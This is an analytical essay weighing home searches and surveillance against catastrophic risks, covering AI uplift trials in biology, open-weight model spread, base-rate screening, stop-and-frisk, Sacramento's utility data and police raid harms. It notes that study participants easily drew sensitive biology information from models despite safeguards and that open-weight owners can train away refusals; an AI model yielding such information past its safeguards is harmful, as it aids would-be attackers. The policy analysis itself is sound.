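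The most serious objection to this conclusion is that the scheme could itself produce a catastrophe, because a government that could watch everybody could suppress all opposition and might never lose power. Hanson, too, warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom accepts this danger but argues that waiting is also dangerous, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a discovery might give only days of warning. A state could build the system, leave it mostly unused, and design it so that several independent bodies must consent before anyone can operate it. He also suggests that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. That reply is weak, because no designer can bind a later government that already controls the cameras, and Bostrom himself describes a system on standby as "turnkey totalitarianism".

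He doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers. He says only that the hypothesis is a reason in favour of stronger surveillance, and that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. That is much too general to justify searching homes for a known machine. Devastation on his definition would mean more than a billion deaths, while the invented weapon kills 1,000. Officials who want to search for it have to produce evidence about the machine and its owners. (Whether a tiny chance of a vast harm should dominate such a decision is a matter for the final weighing.)

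### How much AI models help non-experts

An AI model that gave good advice to a would-be attacker would increase the attacker's chance of success and might encourage more people to try. Researchers call the improvement in the chance of success "uplift". They measure it by giving some people access to AI and others only the internet, then comparing how well the two groups do. Most of this work concerns biology, where the fear is that a model could replace years of training.

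The early trials were small and mostly found little effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists a 2024 exercise with 15 teams and a trial by the AI company Anthropic with 30 experts. Neither found a significant effect. A later trial found an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Sonnet 4.

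*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial, which took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together represent the process of producing a virus.

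Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that so few people succeeded that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. When Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

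If the same ratio applied to a whole attempt in the invented country, AI would raise expected deaths from 100 to about 140, with a range from 74 to 262. That is a substantial increase, but the range is narrow compared with the hundredfold uncertainty about how many people would make an attempt.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a computer-based study, found a much larger effect. It gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards. However, the 4.16-fold gain reflects a rise in accuracy from about 5% to 17%,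 according to *Novice Uplift?* (2026), a critical commentary, so novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong.

The two studies' results probably differ because laboratory work depends on practical skill, which people acquire by doing the work, not by having a model explain the procedure. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

A reanalysis has since weakened that explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, focusing on a planning step that required no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly at this step, but the notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as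 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original figures. The models had often given bad advice, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose the wrong plan might have failed later anyway.

Some of the same scientists, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) that inexperience was never much of a barrier, because the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills. Yet about 94% of the novices in the trial failed the core tasks in eight weeks, even though the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain first. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and need not be a complete novice. *Artificial intelligence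 and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than beginners, because they ask better questions and can recognise a bad answer.

Evidence of this kind goes out of date quickly. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Developers have since released newer models. Written tests are quicker to run, but Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many of the questions no longer distinguish one model from another. Recent improvement has been mostly on the harder tasks, which researchers also think are the most relevant to real danger. An assessor in late 2026 should therefore treat the 2025 laboratory result as a low estimate of how much current models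 can help a novice.

More uplift would not increase the danger in the same proportion. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to suppose that, in a repeat of the laboratory trial, 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the others did. Their median estimate for a major outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift roughly doubled their estimate of the risk. This is reasonable, because better advice for novices does not increase accidents in professional laboratories, and a novice with good advice still needs a motive and materials. However, before the 2025 trial, the forecasters' median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, about five times the actual figure, and the virologists' predictions were the least accurate.

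### How soon these abilities reach private computers

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and close a customer's account. No company has that control over an open-weight model on a private computer, and the owner can train the model to stop refusing. The important measure for a law about possession is therefore how long an ability takes to move from the companies' best models to models that anyone can download.

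Test results give a rough idea of the danger. Zhang and colleagues report that in 2025 the leading closed model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for 13 open-weight models, including the company's own Beam, on a related test about dangerous human pathogens. All 13 scored between 48% and 61%, and a score of 31% is already better than the median expert's. OpenAI released one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, in August 2025 and said it could run on a single 80-gigabyte processor, such as an H100.

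So a model that knew more than most experts about this subject was available for private download while the participants in the laboratory trial were still at work. That suggests a delay of months rather than years, but the two tests differ, and closed models may have passed the experts some time before 2025. The delay could also be longer for other abilities. Beam came first on the pathogen questions but only eleventh of the 13 on two longer tasks that require a model to plan and use software by itself. Reflection AI also cautions that good answers to test questions do not show that a model would help anyone succeed in a laboratory.

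Hardware further delays people who want to run the largest models at home. Beam's roughly 501 billion parameters would take up about 250 gigabytes even if compressed to half a byte each, which is more than three H100s can hold. A small laboratory could afford enough H100s, but few households own that many. Smaller models tend to catch up with larger ones, however, so hardware only delays the spread of an ability.

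Legislators who learn of a dangerous ability in a closed model may therefore have only months to bring controls on release into effect before private individuals have the ability too. After that, the number of holders could rise from a handful of companies to everyone who has downloaded a model with that ability.

### Marginal risk

The 100 deaths expected each year in the invented country are the total danger from attacks with the machine. A ban can't prevent all of them if attackers have another way to do the same thing. An item's marginal risk is the danger it adds beyond what attackers could do without it. Suppose that attackers without the machine would use ordinary workshop tools instead, and would succeed one time in 20 rather than one in ten. Those attacks would still cause 50 deaths a year, so the machine's marginal risk is 50 deaths a year. A search power that found every machine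 would therefore save 50 lives a year, not 100.

Reflection AI reasoned this way when it compared Beam with 12 open-weight models that people could already download. It concluded that releasing Beam would have a "limited" effect on the risks from biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. This is plausible given the pathogen test, on which Beam scored 61.0% and GLM-5.2, an existing Chinese model, scored 60.7%. Confiscating Beam from someone who could still download GLM-5.2 would achieve very little.

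This reasoning is weak because every developer can use it in turn. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each model makes an attacker's success 10% more likely than the last one did. Each company can truthfully say that it added little, but together they have multiplied the danger by about 2.6. In the invented country, that would mean about 260 deaths a year instead of 100.

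The right comparison depends on what the proposed law covers. A ban on one model would leave people with the other models they can get, while a ban on all models above some level of ability would leave them with weaker models and the internet, which is closer to the comparison in the trials where one group had no AI. A wider ban could prevent more danger, but it also affects many more harmless owners. If it comes after the models are already on people's computers, it will prevent only the additional danger from later releases, unless officers can find the existing copies.

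## Checking whether searches would find the dangerous item

Searching homes prevents deaths only if officers enter the right homes and recognise the item. No government can search every home, so officials would have to choose addresses by other means, such as sensors, electricity records or tips from the public. More searches will find nothing if these methods are inaccurate or the item is rare.

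### Why most flagged homes hold nothing

Suppose the country with 10 million homes and 10,000 machines can screen homes remotely, and the screening flags 95% of the homes that contain a machine and only 1% of those that don't. It would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 homes with a machine and 99,900 of the 9,990,000 without one. Officers would have 109,400 homes to search, and about 91% of them would hold no machine.

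Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, because the result depends on how common the item was to begin with. The general formula is:

share of flagged homes that hold the item = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of all homes that hold the item, d is the share of those homes that the screening flags, and f is the share of other homes that it flags by mistake. In the example p is 0.001, d is 0.95 and f is 0.01, which gives 0.087, or about 9%.

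With an item this rare, improving d hardly matters. Flagging every owner would raise the share of flagged homes that hold a machine only from 8.7% to 9.1%. For half of the flagged homes to hold one, the engineers would have to cut the share of homes without a machine that are wrongly flagged from 1% to just under 0.1%. A narrow definition makes the problem worse. If the law covered only 20 machines altered for weapon-making, and the screening worked equally well on those, officers would find just 19 illegal machines among about 100,000 flagged addresses.

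If officers searched all 109,400 homes and seized every machine they found, they would avert at most 95 of the 100 deaths expected that year, or one death for every 1,152 searches. They would avert fewer if some attackers acted before the search or bought another machine afterwards. If attackers could fall back on workshop tools that succeed half as often, officers would need about 2,300 searches to avert each death.

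People planning an attack have the most reason to hide what they own. If the screening finds only 20% of them, the same searches avert 20 deaths, or one for every 5,470 searches. Officials might not notice this if they test the screening on ordinary households. Nearly all owners are harmless and have no reason to hide their machines, so the trial would still show a detection rate of about 95% and overstate the number of lives saved almost fivefold.

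Officials can avoid most of the fruitless searches by using a different method to check each flagged home again before anyone enters. The table shows the results if the second check is as accurate as the first and officers search only homes flagged by both.

| Screening | Homes searched | Share holding a machine | Deaths averted | Searches per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check, finding 95% of attackers | 109,400 | 9% | 95 | 1,152 |
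| One check, finding 20% of attackers | 109,400 | 9% | 20 | 5,470 |
| Two checks, each finding 95% of attackers | 10,024 | 90% | 90 | 111 |
| Two checks, each finding 20% of attackers | 10,024 | 90% | 4 | 2,506 |

A second check spares about 99,000 households a search. But if attackers are good at hiding, it also misses most of those the first check flagged, and the deaths averted fall from 20 to four. A programme can find a machine in nine searches out of ten and still miss nearly all the attackers. The table's figures are also based on the assumption that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a pottery kiln that sets off the first sensor may well set off the second.

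### Hit rates in New York and Sacramento

Between January 2004 and June 2012, New York police made 4.4 million street stops and frisked people they suspected of carrying a weapon 2.3 million times. They found a weapon in 1.5% of the frisks, and about 88% of the stops led to neither an arrest nor a summons. The federal judge Shira Scheindlin (2013) reported these figures in *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al*, where she ruled that the city had violated people's constitutional rights.

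These searches were supposed to be based on individual suspicion. An officer needs reasonable suspicion of a crime to stop somebody, and reasonable suspicion that the person is armed to frisk them. But officers recorded their reasons by ticking boxes, and the reasons were often vague. They ticked "furtive movements" on roughly 42% of the forms and "high crime area" on roughly 55%. By 2009, 36% of the forms named no specific crime. Officers seized weapons in 1.0% of stops of black people and 1.4% of stops of white people, which suggests that they were stopping black people on weaker evidence.

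A low hit rate may mean that a programme is working, because people who expect to be frisked may leave their guns at home. Scheindlin did not decide whether this had happened, and stressed that the case was not about effectiveness. But a programme that deters nobody can also have a low hit rate, so anyone who defends searches as a deterrent needs separate evidence, such as a fall in shootings that nothing else explains.

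The rate rose after the ruling, when police made far fewer stops. The civil liberties group NYCLU (2019) reported that a little under 7% of frisks between 2014 and 2017 found a weapon, roughly four times the earlier rate. All these figures depend on the officers' own paperwork. The court-appointed NYPD Monitor's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025) found that officers had filed no stop report for 23% of the people they stopped. If officers are less likely to report a stop that finds nothing, the true hit rates are lower than the recorded ones.

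Sacramento's search for illegal cannabis growers is closer to the invented example, because it started with remote data about homes. From about 2014 the city's police asked the public electricity company, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District, for lists of households that used a lot of power. The City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025) describes the most recent procedure. About every three months, a civilian employee of the police requested a list of the homes in each zip code that used at least 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month, and removed those outside the city. The utility then picked the homes whose daily pattern of power use was typical of indoor growing.

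In October 2023 that last step reduced 4,800 homes to four. The next three lists had nine, six and nine homes. Officers usually sent warning letters to the lighter users and investigated the heavier ones. They applied for a warrant only once they had probable cause. According to the city, 97% of the 575 search warrants that began with utility data between 2018 and 2023 led officers to illegal cannabis.

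That hit rate is far higher than New York's, probably mainly because of the repeated checks. However, the 97% figure comes from the city's own court brief and covers only the homes that officers still suspected after every check. It leaves out households that police wrongly suspected but never searched under a warrant. EFF, the digital-rights group whose lawyers sued the utility on behalf of its customers, counts more than 33,000 tips from the utility to police over about a decade. The four recent lists contain only 28 households in total, so most of those tips probably came from earlier or less filtered lists.

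Alfonso Nguyen describes two such visits from county sheriff's deputies in EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*. On the first, he says, a deputy without a warrant pushed his wheelchair aside and searched the house. On the second, deputies told him that he used too much electricity, accused him of growing cannabis and threatened to arrest him. He has never grown cannabis, and EFF explains that he uses more power than average because of a spinal injury.

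The 97% figure also leaves out the growers the screening missed. The city says that some growers switched to more efficient equipment to escape detection, and that the police lowered the threshold in response. According to EFF, the threshold fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. With each reduction, the screening flagged more large houses and more homes with air conditioning or heat pumps. One of the utility's analysts admitted using 3,500 kilowatt-hours the month before.

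EFF also alleges that an analyst avoided searching homes in a mostly white neighbourhood, and that a police official removed non-Asian names from a list before passing it on. If so, the police could have had a high hit rate without ever looking at a large part of the population.

At a hearing in October 2025 Judge Shelleyanne Chang called the scheme "a dragnet for all the users within a particular zip code", according to EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026). In its *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), issued on 8 January, the Sacramento County Superior Court held that the utility had broken a state law on the confidentiality of customer data. It ordered the utility to stop giving police such data by zip code unless there was an "ongoing investigation", which did not include regular requests made in the hope of discovering a crime.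 The court rejected the customers' claim under the search and seizure clause of the state constitution, along with all their claims against the city and its police chief.

The city's figures did not affect the utility's liability, because the statute depends on whether police were investigating something, not on how often they were right. A search programme can therefore be unlawful even when its searches find the items police are looking for.

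Sacramento's success would also be hard to repeat with a rarer danger. Indoor cannabis farms use a lot of power in a regular pattern, and the police had hundreds of confirmed cases to learn it from. The invented country has about one attempted attack a year. Officials there would have almost no confirmed cases to test their screening on, so they could not know whether it found 95% of attackers or 20%.

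### How hidden laboratories came to light

Two illicit laboratories in the western United States were discovered through chance observations and tips rather than systematic screening. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in the small Californian town of Reedley, noticed a garden hose sticking out of the wall of a warehouse that had supposedly been empty for more than a decade. She knocked and the people inside let her in. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, she found laboratory equipment, freezers, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice. A few labels named diseases such as HIV, others were in Mandarin or in code, and many vials had no label.

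Harper reported the laboratory to the FBI. About two months later, the FBI told her it had closed its investigation because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the property. Local officials returned with an inspection warrant in March 2023 and later reported finding a refrigerator labelled "Ebola". But the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), citing protocol, did not test the unlabelled samples, Han reported in the South China Morning Post. The authorities then destroyed the suspected biological material, so nobody will ever know what most of the vials contained. The committee blamed the CDC for this, but the agency told Newsweek it "strongly disputes" the criticism. Prosecutors charged the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, with offences relating to fraud and false statements, not with making a weapon.

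Investigators searched a Las Vegas house in January 2026, about a week after somebody told them that its owner was the man in custody over the Reedley laboratory, according to NTD's *Suspected Illegal Biolab Under Investigation in Las Vegas*. The local sheriff did not know what was inside, but he said in the Washington Examiner's *An alleged illegal biological lab was found in Vegas* that the possibility of similar pathogens meant his officers had to "proceed with extreme caution". Newsday reported that they sent in a robot and sampled the air before removing anything. A second house belonging to the same owner contained no suspected biological material.

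The tests supported a less alarming explanation than the sheriff had feared. They found the old influenza samples and test-kit parts already described. The Nevada Office of Emergency Management also lists evidence of test-kit fraud. But laboratory staff had examined only about 1% of the samples by then and planned to test more. Zhu's lawyer denied that his client had any part in a laboratory at the house.

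In both places, finding the vials was easier than finding out whether they were dangerous. A country that searched homes for biological samples would therefore need laboratories as well as officers. If just 1% of the 109,400 flagged homes held as many samples as the Las Vegas house, there would be about 1.4 million samples to test.

These cases are a poor guide to how many laboratories remain hidden, because they include only operators who gave themselves away. They do suggest that the authorities' failure to follow up was a bigger problem than any lack of power to enter homes. In Reedley, the FBI closed its inquiry after a local official had found the laboratory. In Las Vegas, the items had been in the house since late 2023, according to the Nevada Office of Emergency Management, while the owner was a known suspect. Checking what other property he owned would have cost far less than screening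 the city and disturbed almost nobody else.

### Equipment, samples and files

Bulky equipment is the easiest thing to find. It takes up space, needs power and deliveries, and often makes noise or heat noticeable from outside. Large clusters of AI chips are detectable for similar reasons. The owner cannot easily move bulky equipment quickly, and a trained officer can usually recognise it on sight. Removing it also has a lasting benefit if the owner would struggle to replace it.

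A small sample gives almost none of these signs. Its holder can hide it among household goods, disguise it, or move it before officers arrive. Sometimes the equipment that keeps it usable is easier to find than the sample itself, as the freezers in Reedley were. But many people own freezers, so treating such equipment as a clue would lead to many more mistaken searches. A search that misses one vial may achieve very little, because some biological samples can be grown into more.

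Dangerous files, such as weapon designs and AI models, are even harder to find because officials cannot tell from outside a building whether a device holds them. To screen for these files, officials would have to watch what people download or examine the contents of their devices, where people also keep their letters, medical records and work. Even if officers seize a device, encryption may prevent them from reading it.

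Even a search that finds a dangerous file may leave the holder with another copy. If officers have a 95% chance of finding each copy, independent of the others, their chance of finding every copy is about 60% when there are ten and 36% when there are 20. If they have only a 20% chance of finding each copy, their chance of finding both of two copies is 4%. The owner of a file can make a second copy in minutes at no cost, while the owner of a machine would have to buy a second machine to gain the same protection.

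If a file is on a public website, the number of copies in the home hardly matters. If police seized an open-weight model from a flat, its owner could download it again on a new computer, perhaps from a server in another country. The seizure would reduce expected deaths only if it interrupted an attack already under way or if the owner gave up.

Seizure still makes sense when there are few copies. If a thief has taken an unreleased model from a company and not yet passed it on, recovering every copy could keep it from becoming public. The same is true of a weapon design its author has shown to nobody. Speed matters far more here than in a search for a machine, because one upload would make the seizure almost pointless. Investigators need to know where the file is and act at once, so a warrant based on specific evidence suits these cases better than a slow sweep through thousands of flagged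 homes.

A seized copy can also be useful as evidence. It may prove who made the file, who paid for it or who else received it, and so lead police to the supplier. When the file is an image generator built around a real child, destroying even one copy stops its holder from producing more pictures of the victim, although other people may still have copies. If the file is a large AI model, officers may be able to take the hardware that runs it. The owner can replace the model for free but would have to buy new chips.

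## Counting what searches and surveillance cost

If each search takes 20 officer-hours, searching the 109,400 flagged homes in the invented country would take about 2.2 million hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 1,200 officers. If one search in 10,000 seriously injures somebody, the searches would seriously injure about 11 people. Both the hours per search and the injury rate are invented. With two and a half residents per home, about 250,000 people would go through a search in the 99,900 homes that hold no machine.

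Hours and injuries are the easiest burdens to count. An assessor also has to estimate how intrusive people find a search, what lawful activities they give up to avoid one, and which groups officers search most. Governments also tend to find new uses for a power once they have it.

### Deaths and injuries in raids

American police often search homes for drugs by breaking down the door. *Door-Busting Drug Raids Leave a Trail of Blood* (Sack, 2017), a New York Times investigation, counted at least 81 civilians and 13 officers who died in such raids from 2010 to 2016. No federal law requires police to report these raids, so the newspaper assembled its count from public-records requests and thousands of pages of police and court files.

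In May 2014, a raid team in Cornelia, Georgia, broke into a house less than four hours after informants had bought $50 worth of methamphetamine outside it. A deputy threw in a stun grenade, which landed in a playpen and tore open the chest of a 19-month-old boy. The officer who requested the warrant had not put the house under surveillance. She told the team there were no signs of children, although an informant had mentioned a minivan.

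Calculating a death rate for raids requires a count of the raids as well as the deaths. Between 2010 and 2014, Maryland law required police to report every deployment of a SWAT team, a heavily armed special unit. Sack reports that civilians died in nine of the 8,249 deployments and were injured in 95, or about 11 deployments with a death and 115 with an injury for every 10,000. The figures were higher in a smaller sample of 818 SWAT incidents in 11 states, examined by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), in which seven civilians died and 46 people were injured, according to International Business Times' *SWAT Teams Increasingly Militarized, Target Minority Families For Drug Raids*. Maryland's figures are the better guide to the risk because they cover a whole state.

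The table applies both the invented injury rate and Maryland's rates to the invented country, for searches after one remote check and after two.

| | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|
| Homes searched | 109,400 | 10,024 |
| Homes searched that hold no machine | 99,900 | 999 |
| Officer-hours, at 20 per search | 2,188,000 | 200,480 |
| Serious injuries, at the invented rate | 11 | 1 |
| Searches that injure a civilian, at Maryland's rate | 1,260 | 115 |
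| Searches that kill a civilian, at Maryland's rate | 119 | 11 |

At Maryland's rate, searching every home flagged by one check would kill people in about 119 homes and avert at most 95 deaths from the machine.

Maryland's rate is probably too high for this purpose. Its SWAT teams were mostly pursuing people suspected of serious crimes or drug offences, and they forced their way in more than two-thirds of the time. Most of the flagged households, by contrast, would be puzzled families who open the door. But officers who believe a house contains a weapon capable of killing 1,000 people may not knock and wait.

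American law would often let police enter unannounced. They can get permission if they reasonably suspect that announcing themselves would be dangerous or would give residents time to destroy evidence. Sack points out that, perversely, police can use the most force to find the smallest amounts of drugs, because small amounts are quicker to flush away. The same reasoning would apply to a single vial, or to a file that its owner could delete in seconds.

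There is little evidence for police commanders' claim that surprise is the safest method for officers. Officers made up 10% of the people who died in raids where police had to knock first and 20% of those who died in no-knock raids, according to the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank. No-knock raids may involve more dangerous suspects, and nobody knows how many raids of either kind took place. The council says no study has examined whether banning no-knock warrants reduces deaths and injuries.

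Some of the victims pose no threat. Perez and Whitehouse (2024) found that about a quarter of the deaths in the fatal raids of 2010 to 2016 involved unarmed civilians. Digital evidence can also lead officers to the wrong people. In 2012 police in Evansville, Indiana, broke into Louise Milan's home after somebody used her wireless connection to post threats against the police. According to her lawsuit, they handcuffed her and her 18-year-old daughter in front of the neighbours. Investigators who trace the download of a dangerous file to a home connection could easily make the same mistake.

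### How intrusive people find a search

Most searches injure nobody, but people still mind them. In 1993 Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher published a survey that tried to measure how much. They asked members of the public, undergraduates, and American and Australian law students to rate the intrusiveness of 50 kinds of search and seizure. Respondents rated looking through the foliage in a public park least intrusive and a body-cavity search at the border most intrusive. Searching a bedroom and monitoring somebody's telephone for a month also ranked high.

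The people surveyed did not see telephone monitoring as gentler than a search, even though no officer comes to the house. Their rating of it matters when an assessor compares measures.

Members of the public and American law students gave higher ratings than the other two groups, and older people gave higher ratings than younger ones. The results often conflicted with the US Supreme Court's assumptions about which expectations of privacy society considers reasonable. A later survey, *Quantifying Katz*, recommended, as Slobogin and Schumacher had, that judges use research of this kind instead of relying on their own impressions. American courts have received social science since at least *Muller v. Oregon* in 1908, as Fradella (2024) recounts in *Empirical Scholarship in Privacy Jurisprudence*, so this would not be a great departure for them.

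Such ratings can show that most people would rather have an officer look over their garden than search their bedroom, but not how many bedroom searches are as bad as one broken arm. Most respondents were also imagining a search, not remembering one. The 1993 survey was too early to measure how people feel about the search of a phone that holds years of their messages and photographs.

### Lawful activity that people give up

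People who fear attention from the authorities may stop doing things that are legal. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because nobody records the books people didn't read or the experiments they didn't try.

In June 2013 newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet traffic on a vast scale, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether people then avoided sensitive subjects on Wikipedia. He chose 48 articles that matched terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", on a Department of Homeland Security monitoring list. He compared their monthly views before and after the revelations, over 32 months in all.

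Average monthly views fell 19%, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million. After using a statistical model to allow for existing trends and Wikipedia's total traffic, Penney estimated an immediate drop of almost 30% but found no significant change in the longer-term trend.

That second result depends heavily on one article. Wars in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014 drew enormous numbers of readers to the page on Hamas. When Penney removed that page, the immediate drop shrank to just under 20%, but views of the other articles, which had been rising by about 30,000 a month before June 2013, fell by about 33,000 a month afterwards. Removing the Hamas page is reasonable, since the wars clearly distorted its figures, but a finding of lasting harm that appears only when one of the 48 articles is left out needs support from other data.

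Penney acknowledges that he had no true control group, because online surveillance could affect everyone. He also looked at 25 pages on less provocative security topics, such as the border patrol and the CIA, and found only a slight, statistically insignificant dip, according to Strategic Study India (2016). This makes a general loss of interest in security a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out a loss of interest in terrorism itself. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have drawn extra readers to the terrorism pages just before the revelations, which would exaggerate the later fall.

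Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. Earlier researchers found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by 5% after June 2013, according to The Express Tribune's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*. Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each of his topics if they knew the government was monitoring them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was 2.62, slightly below the midpoint.

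In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to surveillance partly because the claimed chilling effects were "too speculative". But the court was deciding whether particular people had suffered enough harm to sue, whereas an assessor is estimating the effect on everybody and can use a rough figure as long as its range is clear. If between 5% and 20% of the harmless owners in the invented country gave up the bench-top machine for fear of a search, 500 to 2,000 people would lose a lawful hobby or a piece of research equipment, and the police figures would not include them.

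### The case of Steve Kurtz

Steve Kurtz, an art professor at the University at Buffalo, kept bacteria at home for his artwork. In May 2004 his wife died there of heart failure, and he called the emergency services. The bacteria led the authorities to investigate whether he was a terrorist, according to Beebe and Herbeck (2008) in *UB art professor Steven Kurtz cleared of federal charges*. FBI agents and a counter-terrorism task force raided the house and took the bacteria, artworks, and research materials for a project on the history of biological warfare, according to Triscott (2008) in *Steve Kurtz case dismissed*.

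Although the bacteria were harmless, federal prosecutors charged Kurtz in June with two counts of mail fraud and two of wire fraud over how he obtained $256 worth of them from Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh. Opinio Juris' *The Collapse of the “Bioterror” Case Against Dr. Steven Kurtz* (2008) reports that the charges carried up to 20 years in prison instead of the usual five because prosecutors brought them under the Patriot Act. Ferrell, who suffered three strokes during the case, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour to avoid a long trial, but Kurtz refused any deal.

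On 21 April 2008 Judge Richard Arcara dismissed the indictment as "insufficient on its face", meaning that the prosecutors' allegations, even if true, did not amount to a crime (eipcp, *Artist cleared of all charges in precedent-setting case*, 2008). The Justice Department did not appeal within the 30 days allowed.

Checking unfamiliar bacteria in a house where a person had just died was reasonable. The search of Kurtz's house was also based on individual suspicion, which a sweep of flagged homes would lack. But most of the harm came after the search, when prosecutors pursued him for almost four years over a purchase that threatened nobody. A tally of injuries and officer-hours would include very little of that harm. An assessor should therefore ask what happens to people after officers find something odd but harmless. In the invented country, officers would find machines in about 9,500 homes,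 and at most one or two of those owners would be planning an attack that year.

### Who gets searched

A national average can hide a heavy burden on a few neighbourhoods. Sack reports that in an ACLU study of 20 cities, 42% of people subjected to SWAT raids with search warrants were black and 12% were Hispanic. Half of the 81 civilians in the New York Times count belonged to minority groups. Perez and Whitehouse also found that black people were over-represented among the dead. According to the ACLU's own summary, almost 80% of the SWAT raids it studied were searches of homes, usually for drugs.

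These shares do not prove that police chose their targets unfairly, because they depend on who lives in those cities and where police have evidence of drug dealing. Hit rates are a better test of bias, and in New York they suggested that police stopped black people on weaker evidence. For the assessor, an unequal burden is still a harm even when nobody intends it. People who see armed officers enter house after house on their street may stop reporting crimes or answering questions, and investigators depend on tips from the public to find hidden laboratories.

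Remote screening could concentrate searches just as much. Suppose that a tenth of homes in the invented country have some harmless piece of equipment, such as an old heating system, that often sets off the sensors. If those homes received half of the mistaken flags, about one in 20 of them would be searched needlessly, compared with one in 180 of the others. The overall error rate would still be 1%, so officials who looked only at that figure would not notice the disparity.

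### New uses for an old power

Los Angeles and other large cities created the first SWAT teams in the late 1960s and early 1970s to deal with riots and gun battles. Smaller places copied them but had few riots, so they used the teams for drug searches. The criminologist Peter Kraska estimates that SWAT deployments rose about fifteenfold between 1980 and 2000. Sack documents that by the 2010s police were also forcing their way into homes over illegal poker games, home-made spirits and neglected pets. In 2011 officers in Marine City, Michigan, raided a house for evidence of graffiti, including spray paint and markers. They made the residents lie on the floor at gunpoint and, according to the residents, found nothing.

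Utah has required police to report forced entries and tactical deployments since 2014. According to the Utah Commission on Criminal and Juvenile Justice's *LET Annual Reporting*, the typical incident up to 2021 involved a warrant for a suspected drug crime.

When police use dangerous raids against lesser crimes, each raid can prevent less harm, but the people inside face much the same risk. Some raids may prevent very little. Researchers in Kansas City, Missouri, randomly chose blocks for highly visible armed raids and compared them with blocks under ordinary policing. The Council on Criminal Justice reports that they found no statistically significant effect on violent crime.

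The same temptation would arise in the invented country. It would train 1,200 officers to search houses, and after the first year most of the machines the sensors could detect would be gone. Ministers would then have to disband the force or give it something else to look for. An assessor should ask for an estimate of the power's cost in its tenth year as well as its first.

SWAT deployments can also fall. Maryland's police deployed SWAT teams 1,689 times in the year to June 2014, according to the Maryland Statistical Analysis Center's *Fifth Report to the State of Maryland* (2014). In 2024 they deployed them 1,071 times and carried out only 41 no-knock warrants, according to the Maryland Governor's Office of Crime Prevention and Policy's *SWAT Team Deployment and No-Knock Search Warrants 2024 Report* (2025). A change in the reporting form may account for some of the fall. Nobody can trace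 the fall year by year, because the legislature let the reporting law lapse in 2014 and did not restore it until 2021.

### Could monitoring cost less?

Defenders of searches can fairly say that the worst cases are rare. Sack counted about 12 civilian deaths a year, in a country where police shoot and kill nearly 1,000 people annually. Many of the harms come from how officers search. A daytime visit by two people who knock would be far safer than a night raid, and better rules on entry could reduce the harm further. The invented rate of one serious injury in 10,000 searches is plausible only for daytime visits like these.

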